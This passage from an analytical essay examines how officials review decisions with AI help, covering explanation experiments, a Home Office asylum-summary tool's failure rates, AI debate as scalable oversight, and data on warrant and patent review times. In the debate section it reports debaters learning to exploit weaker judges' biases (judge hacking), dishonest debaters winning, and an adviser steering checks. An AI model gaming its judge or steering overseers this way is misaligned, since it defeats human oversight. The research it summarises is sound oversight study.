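This is encouraging where the software is wrong and the official is right, because the official will probably notice the error, but it doesn't help where both make the same mistake. An official who already suspects people who move house often will accept the score of 74 more readily, with or without an explanation. The same habit makes fair software less useful to a biased official, because she can ignore advice that would have corrected her.

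### Meta-analyses of newer experiments

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results from experiments in 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in which people chose between fixed options. People who had AI advice with an explanation did better than people with no help (4,589 participants). But compared with people who had the AI's advice alone (7,706 participants), the explanation added little. The reported gains were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

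Haag also found that it made no significant difference whether an explanation showed which facts counted most, showed what change would alter the result, or gave similar cases. This fits the older experiments, in which seeing the simple formula did not noticeably improve people's estimates for ordinary apartments.

Average performance doesn't show whether explanations make people worse at detecting errors. Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, a reviewer accepts 80 of the right answers and corrects six of the ten wrong ones, so she decides 86 cases correctly. With an explanation, she accepts 85 of the right answers but corrects only three of the wrong ones, so she decides 88 correctly. Her average has improved, but she corrects half as many of the software's errors.

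Agreement rates, like override rates, are hard to interpret without knowing how many of the AI's recommendations were wrong. For example, in an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendation.

Explanations may work better when people learn whether they were right. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 74 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and that explanations did not change this. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025). In the typical study, people worked through 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told the right answers. Only ten of the 74 studies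 had groups that were told the right answer after each case.

| What participants had | Joint performance compared with the better of human and AI alone | Range of likely values |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, but not the right answers | 0.31 standard deviations worse | 0.48 worse to 0.11 worse |
| Explanations and the right answers | 0.30 standard deviations better | 0.18 worse to 0.48 better |

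The loss in the first row is well established, but the gain in the second could be zero. The second row rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for the first. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so something else about the studies may explain the difference between the rows. The pattern remained when Berger and colleagues checked the study characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded.

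The apartment experiments suggest that the choice of cases for feedback also matters. Participants did learn the real prices during practice, but none of the ten practice apartments had one bedroom and several bathrooms. So they could learn how far to trust the model on ordinary apartments, but not that it would fail badly on unusual ones like these.

Officials often get no feedback on their decisions, as when a judge detains a defendant. An agency could make up for this by letting them practise on resolved cases, including some in which the software was badly wrong.

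Most of this evidence concerns charts, lists of factors and similar displays. A language model can instead write out reasons for a prediction and answer a reviewer's questions. Researchers have begun to test such assistants, as in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025). An assistant could help an official who wonders why a new bank account adds 25 points, but she has to notice something odd before she can ask about it. Fluent reasons may also make her think she understands the score when they do not describe how the software produced it. Experiments should therefore include wrong predictions and count how many the participants catch.

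### Lay participants, short tasks and no stakes

In the apartment experiments, participants received a flat payment of between $1 and $2.50, and nobody lost a home or an income if they were wrong. Officials work under different conditions, but it is hard to say whether those conditions make them better or worse at catching errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research finding that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance on software, while having to answer to other people reduces it. A Social Security judge with a target of 500 decisions a year faces both time pressure and accountability, since she has to sign her decisions.

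Experience could also help or hurt. Officials know more about their subject than people recruited online know about New York apartments, so they may spot an odd case sooner. But they also see far more than 30 cases, and someone who has accepted the software's advice hundreds of times without trouble may stop checking it. An experiment with a single session cannot measure this.

Most experiments also need a correct answer to compare with people's decisions. Researchers can check an estimate of an apartment's price against what it sold for, but they can't look up whether an asylum seeker told the truth. These experiments are therefore weaker evidence about decisions that depend on credibility or on how much risk is acceptable.

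Even a trial with real judges may not show how they would respond to scores in regular use. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a judge's response to a score depends partly on the experiment's design, such as which cases come with a score. For example, a judge who sees a score in one case out of ten may study it carefully, but look less closely once every case has one. The paper does not measure this effect, but it gives agencies a reason to keep checking how judges use scores after a successful trial.

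The apartment experiments also put everything a participant needed to know on one screen. People gave too little weight to a third bathroom even though it was one of just eight facts shown. An official with a 3,000-page file would first have to find the page that mentions a comparable detail.

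## Experiments and trials with reviewers who see only part of the file

An official who cannot read all 3,000 pages of a file may decide from a summary, or after listening to two advocates who have read the file and disagree about it. Government departments have tried using summaries written by language models. Researchers call the second method debate, and it has been used mostly in experiments.

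### AI summaries against staff summaries

In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a five-week trial for ASIC, Australia's financial services regulator. The trial used Llama2-70B, a Meta language model, to summarise public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Ten ASIC staff of varying seniority did the same task, according to a press article quoted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five ASIC employees then scored the summaries, and nobody told them that software had written some. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the staff summaries scored 61 out of 75 and the AI summaries 35. The assessors complained that the AI summaries missed key points, contained false information and emphasised odd things. They thought the tool could create more work than it saved, because somebody would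 have to check its output.

Those scores are now out of date. The model was already getting old when it was tested, and the testers had spent only one week adjusting it and its instructions. But the design was good, because the assessors compared AI and human summaries of the same documents and did not know which were which. The Home Office's later pilot of asylum summaries compared caseworkers who had an AI summary with caseworkers who had none, so it could not show whether a colleague would have written a better summary.

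### Time saved in the asylum pilot

The Home Office ran its pilot in two eight-week phases in 2024. In the first, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In the second, 45 used them and 15 did not. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes less on average to review interview transcripts, a 32% reduction. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

The caseworkers logged their own times, and the department chose the two participating units because they were available. Specialists had checked every summary beforehand and withdrawn the 9% that were faulty. The 23-minute saving does not account for the specialists' time, so if they needed 23 minutes to check each summary, the department saved no time overall.

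Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase. Of these, 77% felt that the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed later felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, since caseworkers may not notice when a summary shapes their view of a case.

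The check that found similar decision quality in both groups could have missed a large difference. ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, a report by the independent inspectorate of borders and immigration, includes the Home Office's own quality scores. In the year to March 2025, about 7% of sampled decisions fell into the worst category, which covers outcomes that are probably wrong and serious failures on matters such as safeguarding. Suppose the Home Office had checked all 334 decisions made with summaries and all 95 made without, when in fact it checked only some of them. The usual margin of error for the difference between the groups would have been:

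1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.058

The summaries could therefore have raised the share of very bad decisions from 7% to 12%, and the result might still have looked like chance.

The 23 minutes were saved on reading the transcript, which caseworkers must still read in full. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the summary therefore saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. That is slightly too strong, because people read faster when they know what to expect, and caseworkers in the pilot said the summary reminded them of the case and told them the basis of the claim. But it would be surprising if this alone cut reading time by a third.

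Staff and their managers can also disagree about whether a tool saves time. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers a 14-week trial in which 218 staff used Microsoft's Copilot for various office tasks. Most participants reported a positive effect on work processes, while most managers reported none. The managers may have been too far from the work to notice small savings, or the participants may have overestimated them.

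### Failure rates in live use

All asylum caseworkers received the summary tool in April 2026. Between April and July, Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. They re-examined 56 summaries and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. The Electronic Immigration Network reports these figures in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The campaign's own report, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, concludes that error rates in live use are higher than the pilot's 9%.

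That may be true, but the two rates measure different things. In the pilot, specialists could withdraw a summary for missing information. Illingworth quotes the Home Office's description of the live check, in which a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on relevance alone. The 22% may therefore include summaries that were accurate but not useful. It may also exclude readable summaries that lacked an essential fact, and so would not meet the Australian High Court's condition that a summary be accurate and complete in essentials.

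Open Rights Group also objects that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced, so this percentage relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases. The small percentage matters because the specialists can correct only the summaries they check, but it hardly affects how precisely they can measure the error rate. A random sample of 203 is about as precise for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, and it would put the true rate of confirmed failures at roughly 10% to 20%.

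Other safeguards catch few of the remaining errors. The Home Office's regular quality assurance checks whether a caseworker considered all the documents, according to Norris, but Illingworth reports that it does not cover the summary itself. Caseworkers can report a bad summary by email, and sent seven reports in four months. The Home Office told WIRED it would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

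The department's output does not show the time saving either. Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect these numbers, so they do not show that the tool slowed anyone down.

### A year of faulty summaries

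Illingworth gives the Home Office's average caseload as 17,515 a month, or about 210,000 a year. The table assumes one summary per case, although the real number of summaries may be much lower. It shows how many faulty summaries would reach caseworkers in a year if nobody removed them first.

| Share of summaries with a fault | Where the rate comes from | Faulty summaries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | Withdrawn in the 2024 pilot | 18,900 |
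| 15% | Failed the second check in 2026 | 31,500 |
| 22% | Failed the first check in 2026 | 46,200 |

Most of these faults would not change a decision. A fault does so only if the caseworker misses the relevant part of the transcript and the fact matters to the outcome. If caseworkers missed it in one case in ten, and one fault in five concerned a decisive fact, a 15% error rate would lead to:

31,500 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 630 wrong decisions a year

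The one-in-ten and one-in-five figures are made up. The calculation shows that the harm depends as much on how caseworkers read as on the quality of the software's summaries. If caseworkers missed the passage in half of the cases, the same summaries would lead to 3,150 wrong decisions.

A caseworker who has used 20 summaries at this error rate has almost certainly had a faulty one:

1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.96

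A caseworker can know that a summary is faulty without knowing which one. She can sometimes spot a false statement, such as an arrest dated after the applicant had left the country, but nothing in a summary shows that something has been left out. If an applicant said that the police came to her house twice, and the summary mentions only the first visit, it reads like a complete account of one visit. The caseworker can find the second visit only in the transcript, and 50 pages take about an hour to read. The applicant does not see the summary, and according to Illingworth, a minister wrote in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used".

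### Conclusions that become too broad

A summary can sound true and still overstate its source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when asked for accuracy. Three, including GPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

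Suppose a study found that a drug relieved pain in men under 50 over six weeks. The summary "the drug relieves pain" omits the limits on sex, age and time. An official deciding whether to fund the drug for elderly women would need all three. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering a model's temperature, which makes its word choices less random, and testing models specifically for omitted limits.

The asylum tool also uses GPT-4o, but an interview is a different kind of text, and the study does not show that the tool overstates what applicants say. Overstatement would still be harmful there. If an applicant says she "mostly" stayed indoors after a threat, and the summary leaves out "mostly", a caseworker may treat a trip to the market as a contradiction.

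Mistakes in a summary can also carry over into the next document. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges, who hear appeals against asylum refusals, have received training on a restricted version of Copilot. They may use it to summarise bundles of evidence, but not to analyse them. They may also use it to compare a draft decision with summaries of the evidence and arguments, and list anything the draft fails to address. This would catch a point the judge forgot only if the summaries included it.

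### How debate can shorten a file

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker system judges which is right. Similarly, an official who cannot examine everything in a file can find out where two well-informed parties disagree and look there.

Suppose a company and an agency disagree about a 1,024-page calculation of compensation for a closed mine, and the judge has read none of it. Each page's result is calculated from the result on the page before. The parties agree on the starting figure, but the company's final result is £9 million and the agency's is £6 million.

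She asks both parties what the figure should be at the end of page 512. If they give the same answer, their disagreement starts later, and she can set aside the first half. If they give different answers, it started earlier, and she can set aside the second half. She then asks about the middle of the remaining part, and continues in the same way:

1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

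After ten questions, one page remains. The parties agree on the figure at the top but disagree about the one at the bottom, so the judge does that page's arithmetic herself. Reading the whole calculation at average speed would have taken about 21 hours. A calculation twice as long would need only one more question.

A dishonest party cannot easily avoid being caught. Suppose the agency answers every question correctly and the company lies about the total. If the company gives a false figure for page 512, the judge searches the first half, where its figures first go wrong. If it gives the true figure, she searches the second half. Either way, she reaches a page where the company starts from a correct figure and claims a wrong result.

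### Files that cannot be halved

Halving works when each step depends on earlier steps in a fixed way, at least one party knows the right answer at every step, and the judge can check a single step alone. Someone must also dispute the mistake. If both parties overlook a wrong figure on page 40, they will agree about that page and the judge will never look at it.

Many official files lack this structure. A judge cannot tell from any one page whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth. If her dates are slightly inconsistent in six places, a judge who sees only one may reasonably call it a slip, though all six together might suggest an invented story. Medical evidence for a disability claim also often builds up from many entries that prove little individually. When a minister weighs a prisoner's offences against the interests of his children, the two sides may agree on every fact and still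 disagree about the outcome.

Halving a file leaves the reviewer less to read, but it does not make the remaining page less technical. The method can therefore fail even on a calculation if judging the disputed step requires expertise. In *Bushell*, the motorway case, objectors disputed the assumption that car ownership would follow an S-shaped curve. A judge could have found that assumption within a few questions and still not known whether it was sound.

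Judges can rule on a single point even when the dispute doesn't involve a chain of calculations. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) deals with tests of AI systems in which nobody can check the answers from beginning to end. Its judges decide only whether one specific claim that evidence could disprove is correct, which makes them less likely to reward a fluent style. An official could ask two advocates to narrow a dispute about a medical file to whether a scan on a particular page shows a fracture, but somebody has to confirm that the outcome depends on that scan.

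### Judges who have not read the text

Several experiments have tested debate on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The debaters know more of the text than the judge, as advocates would with a long file. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not make judges more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). This matters because an official with little time would probably want a short debate, and one argument from each side may only show her that both answers can be made to sound plausible.

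Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with debaters who had the source text and a judge who did not. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question him. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges who went wrong with a human adviser often did so because he had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent with the same text can point to the passage that an adviser avoids.

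Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges who could not see the text. The judges did better when the debaters were trained or selected to be more persuasive, which suggests that in this setting it was easier to argue well for the truth than for a falsehood.

Debate's advantage seems to depend on some of the text being hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and others in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These findings favour debate for files too long for the official to read, since advocates who have read the file know things that the official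 does not. They are less encouraging for a short file that nobody understands.

### A debate experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate can correct people who start with a false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns each of at most 100 words, so a judge could read a whole debate in under three minutes. The researchers aimed for about half of the judges to begin with the wrong general belief. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In total, 507 people took part in the five experiments.

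| Method | Correct before | Correct after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, then the same question | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate with several judges and weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Debate improved the judges' answers to the question debated, but a single adviser did not. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the p-value for that result was 1.0. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method had no effect. A low value is evidence that the method worked, so a value of 1.0 gives no good evidence that the benefit carried over.

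Even after a debate, 42% of the judges chose the false statement, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. An agency could hardly defend that error rate. Judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often, so an agency might send a case to someone else when the judge is unsure.

Language models did less well as judges. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using a panel of several models did not significantly help. When the panel members were alike and discussed the case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The opposite happened on panels of different models. These results give little support to an agency that wants software to judge debates for its officials.

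*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, who compared four games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the two systems, but success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

Debaters can also learn to win by exploiting the judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker AI judge improved answers to mathematical questions but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In a 2026 theoretical paper, Voudouris and colleagues argue that judges' predictable errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that juries of different kinds of people may help. Officials face a similar risk when the same company appears before them every month and learns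 which arguments they accept.

### Arguments too tangled to check

Halving fails if the honest party knows that a conclusion is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Suppose a developer submits a 200-step argument that a dam is safe. The agency's engineer has measured water leaking through the dam, so she is sure that some step is false, but every step looks right to her. When the judge asks whether the first 100 steps are sound, she cannot answer. The developer may not know where the mistake is either.

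Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A judge who takes the engineer's silence as agreement will approve an unsafe dam. The argument can be weak even if each step is very likely to be correct. If each has a 99.5% chance of being right, and mistakes occur independently, the chance that all 200 are right is:

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The judge cannot solve the problem by rejecting every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because she would also reject correct ones. In this example, she can settle the matter by looking at the water from the leak, but she cannot check a forecast of traffic or crime that way.

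In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to reduce the problem. One party breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The engineer could then express doubt about a group of steps without identifying the false one. This is a theoretical result about idealised debaters, and an official would still need a way to tell a well-founded estimate from an invented one.

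*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* takes a different approach, in which a person checks the claims of a single AI adviser over several rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If the first happens at most 10% of the time and the second at most 5%, a false claim survives one round at most 15% of the time, and three rounds at most 0.3%:

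0.15³ ≈ 0.003

These limits have to hold whatever the adviser has said earlier. They would fail if he steered the official towards checks his claim was certain to pass, for example by suggesting which pages to open.

### A debate or a single summary

The best argument for debate, for an official, is that it gives somebody a reason to find omissions. Suppose one advocate argues for granting asylum and another for refusing it, and both have the transcript. The advocate for asylum would want to mention the second police visit that a summary left out, and could quote the page. The official could then read that page instead of all 50. But neither advocate has a reason to mention a fact that helps neither side, such as a sign that the applicant needs medical care. If both advocates are copies of one language model, they may also overlook the same things.

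Debate also gives a weak case as much space as a strong one. An official who would have decided an easy claim correctly may then see it as evenly balanced. A neutral summary avoids this if it is accurate, and it suits files where the parties disagree about little.

The experiments understate how useful a single adviser would usually be in an office. Their adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed him would be right only half the time. If an agency's summaries lead to the right answer in 85% of cases, an official who always believes them will be right that often, and debate would be an improvement only if it raised her accuracy above 85%. Carro and colleagues' judges chose correctly 57.6% of the time, though the questions were unfamiliar and chosen partly so that many judges would start out wrong.

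An agency could keep the summaries and have officials check the points on which two of them disagree. Two different language models would each summarise the transcript, and software would list the differences with page references. If each model independently omitted a given fact 10% of the time, both would omit it 1% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because models trained on similar text probably make many of the same mistakes. The agency could measure it by having staff read a random sample of complete transcripts, including some on which the summaries agree.

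## Records and surveys of how officials review

Researchers can study how officials review files by using records that were not made for research, such as the times when a judge opened an application and signed it. Unlike experiments, where people know they are being watched, these records cover many real decisions. But researchers who use them rarely know which cases were hard or which ones the official got wrong.

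### Three minutes for a search warrant

In the United States, police usually need a judge's warrant to search a home or a phone. An officer sets out the facts in a sworn written statement called an affidavit. The judge must decide whether there is probable cause, meaning good reason, though not proof, to expect evidence of a crime there. The suspect normally doesn't know about the application and can't answer it, so the judge is the main check on the police before the search. The law sets no minimum time for reading the affidavit, as law professor Julie Jonas explains in Jeff Wagner's CBS News report *How does a search warrant get approved?*

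Utah moved its warrant applications online in 2008. An officer fills in a template, and the judge on call, who can be alerted at any hour, opens the application electronically. The system records to the second when the officer submits the application, when the judge first opens it and when the judge decides. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these times to measure how long nearly 120 judges spent on 33,465 applications between March 2017 and January 2020. As far as they know, no other state records when the judge opens an application, so elsewhere nobody can separate the time a judge spent reading it from the time it spent waiting.

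| Outcome | Applications | Median time (min:sec) | The fastest tenth took at most | Average without extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2:50 | 0:57 | 6:47 |
| Refused | 2,195 | 6:54 | 2:33 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 6:32 | 0:30 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 3:03 | 0:57 | 9:03 |

Judges approved about 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% eventually, excluding those that officers withdrew. With withdrawn applications included, the rates are 90% and 97%, according to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship. Judges were quick long before the online system. In 1985 Richard Van Duizend and colleagues published a study of 84 warrant proceedings, which took a median of two minutes and 12 seconds.

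Refusals took more than twice as long as approvals. In principle they should be quicker, since a judge can stop reading as soon as she finds that something essential is missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Refusals may also take longer because the judge has to write a reason.

### Whether the judges read the affidavits

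The median approved affidavit had 979 words, which would take just over four minutes to read at average speed. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, which included opening the document, deciding, and editing the warrant. Judges probably read legal text faster than other people, so the researchers repeated the comparison at speeds from 350 to 650 words a minute. Even at 650, about the speed at which people scan a text for particular words, a substantial share of the approvals were too quick for the judge to have read the whole affidavit.

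But a judge may not need to read everything. The state's template accounts for 188 words of a typical affidavit, and officers add a passage about their own training and experience. The researchers used a language model to pick out only the facts of each case, which came to a median of 465 words. At average speed:

465 ÷ 238 ≈ 1.95 minutes ≈ 1 minute 57 seconds

A judge who went straight to the facts could therefore read a typical set at normal speed and have 53 seconds left to decide and issue the warrant. The median looks much less alarming on this comparison, but many approvals were too fast for the judge to have read even the facts.

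If judges read the affidavits, longer ones should take longer to review. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. De Figueiredo told UConn Today, in *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform*, that this suggests judges "are only doing a perfunctory reading".

That conclusion goes further than the figure allows. A few extreme values can hide a relationship of this kind, and the data include approvals that took as long as 43 hours, presumably because a judge opened a document and left it. When the researchers allowed for the type of warrant, the judge's background, the district and the time, every 600 extra words went with about one extra minute. Their own figures by type of crime also show some relationship:

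| Type of crime | Median words | Median approval time | Words per minute implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle, mostly drink-driving | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |

The last column is rough, because the affidavit of median length and the review of median time may come from different applications. The researchers emphasise that review times for the last four types differ by less than a minute, although the affidavits differ in length by hundreds of words. But judges spent nearly twice as long on vice cases as on motor vehicle cases, and the vice affidavits were about twice as long. This looks more like quick or selective reading than no reading at all.

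The researchers had no direct measure of how complex an affidavit was, so they used the type of crime as a stand-in. They also checked whether simple applications explained the short approval times, and found that they didn't. The median approval time rose only to 3:11 without drink-driving cases, which mostly ask for a blood test and follow a standard form. It rose to 2:53 without applications that the judge had already seen once, and fell to 2:38 without affidavits that were near-copies of others.

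### Approvals in under a minute

The most worrying evidence concerns the fastest approvals. Leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 applications within 60 seconds. These affidavits were no shorter than the rest, with a median of 1,008 words. In one of them, police asked to enter a home at night without knocking. The affidavit ran to nearly 2,700 words, mostly facts, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds:

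2,700 ÷ 46 × 60 ≈ 3,520 words a minute

That is more than three times the top speed for skimming, so the judge must have left most of it unread. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant for "[a] rose gold iPhone" with a broken screen protector. The warrant did not say whose phone it was, so as written, it would have let the police seize anyone's. The mistake probably did no harm, but a judge who had read the final text would have noticed it.

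Some of the one-minute approvals are easier to defend because about half of the affidavits closely resembled another. Officers investigating a group often submit nearly identical applications for each suspect, and a judge who has just read the first can reasonably spend less time on the second.

The researchers also read 231 randomly selected approved applications. Most seemed justified, but several gave very thin reasons. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and wanted DNA from two people in the car, without explaining what the DNA would prove. The researchers do not say how many of the 231 a judge should have refused, so their review does not provide an error rate.

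Approval rates also varied among judges, from below 80% to nearly 100%. In one district, the slowest judges typically took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. De Figueiredo and colleagues rightly conclude that the process as a whole is not a rubber stamp, since judges who refuse one application in 20 must be reading at least part of what they receive. But whether an application is approved seems to depend partly on which judge is on call, and police officers told the researchers that they sometimes waited for a more favourable judge's shift.

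### What the Utah data leave open

The researchers have the text of only the approved affidavits, because the state does not keep refused ones for long, so they can't compare the two to see why judges refused some. They also have no independent standard for how long a review should take or how many applications deserve approval. A 98% approval rate could mean that officers know the legal standard and rarely submit weak applications, or that hurried judges miss the weak ones, and the researchers think both are true.

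If the logged time is wrong, it is usually too long, because a judge may open an application and then answer the telephone. It could also be too short. Some judges said the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of this but acknowledge that they probably could not have detected it in the data they received.

The Utah Judiciary disputed the study in an April 2026 statement, which appears in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). It said it had told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that they had chosen not to make the corrections it suggested. The average review time in its own data was about 12 minutes.

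An average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. Suppose that a judge reviews ten applications, spending three minutes on each of nine and 93 minutes on the tenth:

(9 × 3 + 93) ÷ 10 = 12 minutes

Her average is 12 minutes, although she spent three minutes on almost every case. The study's average is 22 minutes 45 seconds with every record included and 9 minutes 3 seconds without the 17 longest, so the judiciary's figure lies between them. KSL NewsRadio exaggerated the disagreement by calling the three-minute median an average. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) had already reported the same pattern in earlier data from the system, with an average of about eight minutes although judges approved nearly 60% of the warrants in under three minutes.

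The complaint about inaccurate data is potentially more serious, but the published statement does not identify any error. The judiciary could settle much of the argument by publishing its own median and the corrections it wanted. In 2019, the courts responded to a proposal to review warrants by saying there was no evidence of judges violating anyone's rights (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). That response means little unless someone rereads approved warrants to look for violations.

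De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest occasional random audits, with another judge reviewing an hour of a judge's decisions as she made them. Alternatively, judges could go over a selection of their past decisions with colleagues, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. If the auditors did not know the original outcomes, their decisions would also provide part of the missing standard. The researchers are more doubtful about a compulsory minimum review time, because officers would wait longer but judges might read no more than before.

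### Whether more time changes the decision

The Utah data can't show that judges would have refused more warrants if they had taken longer, because the quality of an application may affect both the review time and the outcome. A judge may quickly approve an application that is plainly sound and spend longer on a doubtful one. Comparisons between judges have a similar problem. Judges were about 13 seconds faster for each year they had served, but senior judges may get the shifts with simpler applications.

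Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found a better test at the US Patent Office. Its examiners decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough for a patent. They have about 19 hours on average to read an application, search for earlier inventions, write to the applicant and deal with the reply. The office sets the allowance by a formula:

hours allowed = standard hours for the technology ÷ factor for the examiner's grade

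The factor rises with promotion, from 0.7 at a junior grade to 1.35 at a senior one. In a field where the standard is 20 hours, the junior examiner gets about 29 hours and the senior one about 15.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. As the time allotted to each application fell, the examiners reviewed applications less thoroughly and granted more patents. The additional patents appeared to be of below-average quality.

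The examiner data support a causal claim better than the warrant data do, because a rule reduces an examiner's time regardless of what she thinks of the application. Judges in Utah chose how long to spend on each warrant application after opening it. Following the same examiner also removes the differences between strict and lenient examiners.

Promoted examiners have more experience, which might make them more confident about granting patents. But experience builds up gradually, so a change that coincides with promotion points to the shorter hours. Senior examiners also work with less supervision, which could affect their decisions too. To rule that out completely, the office would have to allocate hours at random.

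De Figueiredo and colleagues cite two other studies on this point. *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011), by Bert Huang, examined American appeal courts that had an unexpected surge of immigration cases after 2001. The overburdened courts began to find fewer problems in trial judges' rulings in unrelated civil cases. Jonathan Petkun, however, found that a deadline for US federal judges made them faster, with only mixed evidence that they made more mistakes. The harm from having less time therefore probably depends on what officials give up. A judge who stops putting off a decision loses little, but an examiner who stops searching early may miss the invention that should have defeated the application.

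These findings are averages over many decisions, so they can't prove that an official neglected a particular file, which is usually the question before a court. They are more useful to the people who set officials' targets. Like the patent examiners, the Social Security judges who must issue 500 decisions a year have their time limited by someone else.

### How rarely officials override software

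Agencies that use scoring software often have another kind of record, the override rate. The best-known European figures are low.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland has since abandoned the system. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the tool in 3.2% of cases. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how much danger a woman who reports domestic violence faces from her partner. An external audit by the Eticas Foundation (2022) reported that officers kept the software's result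 in 95% of cases.

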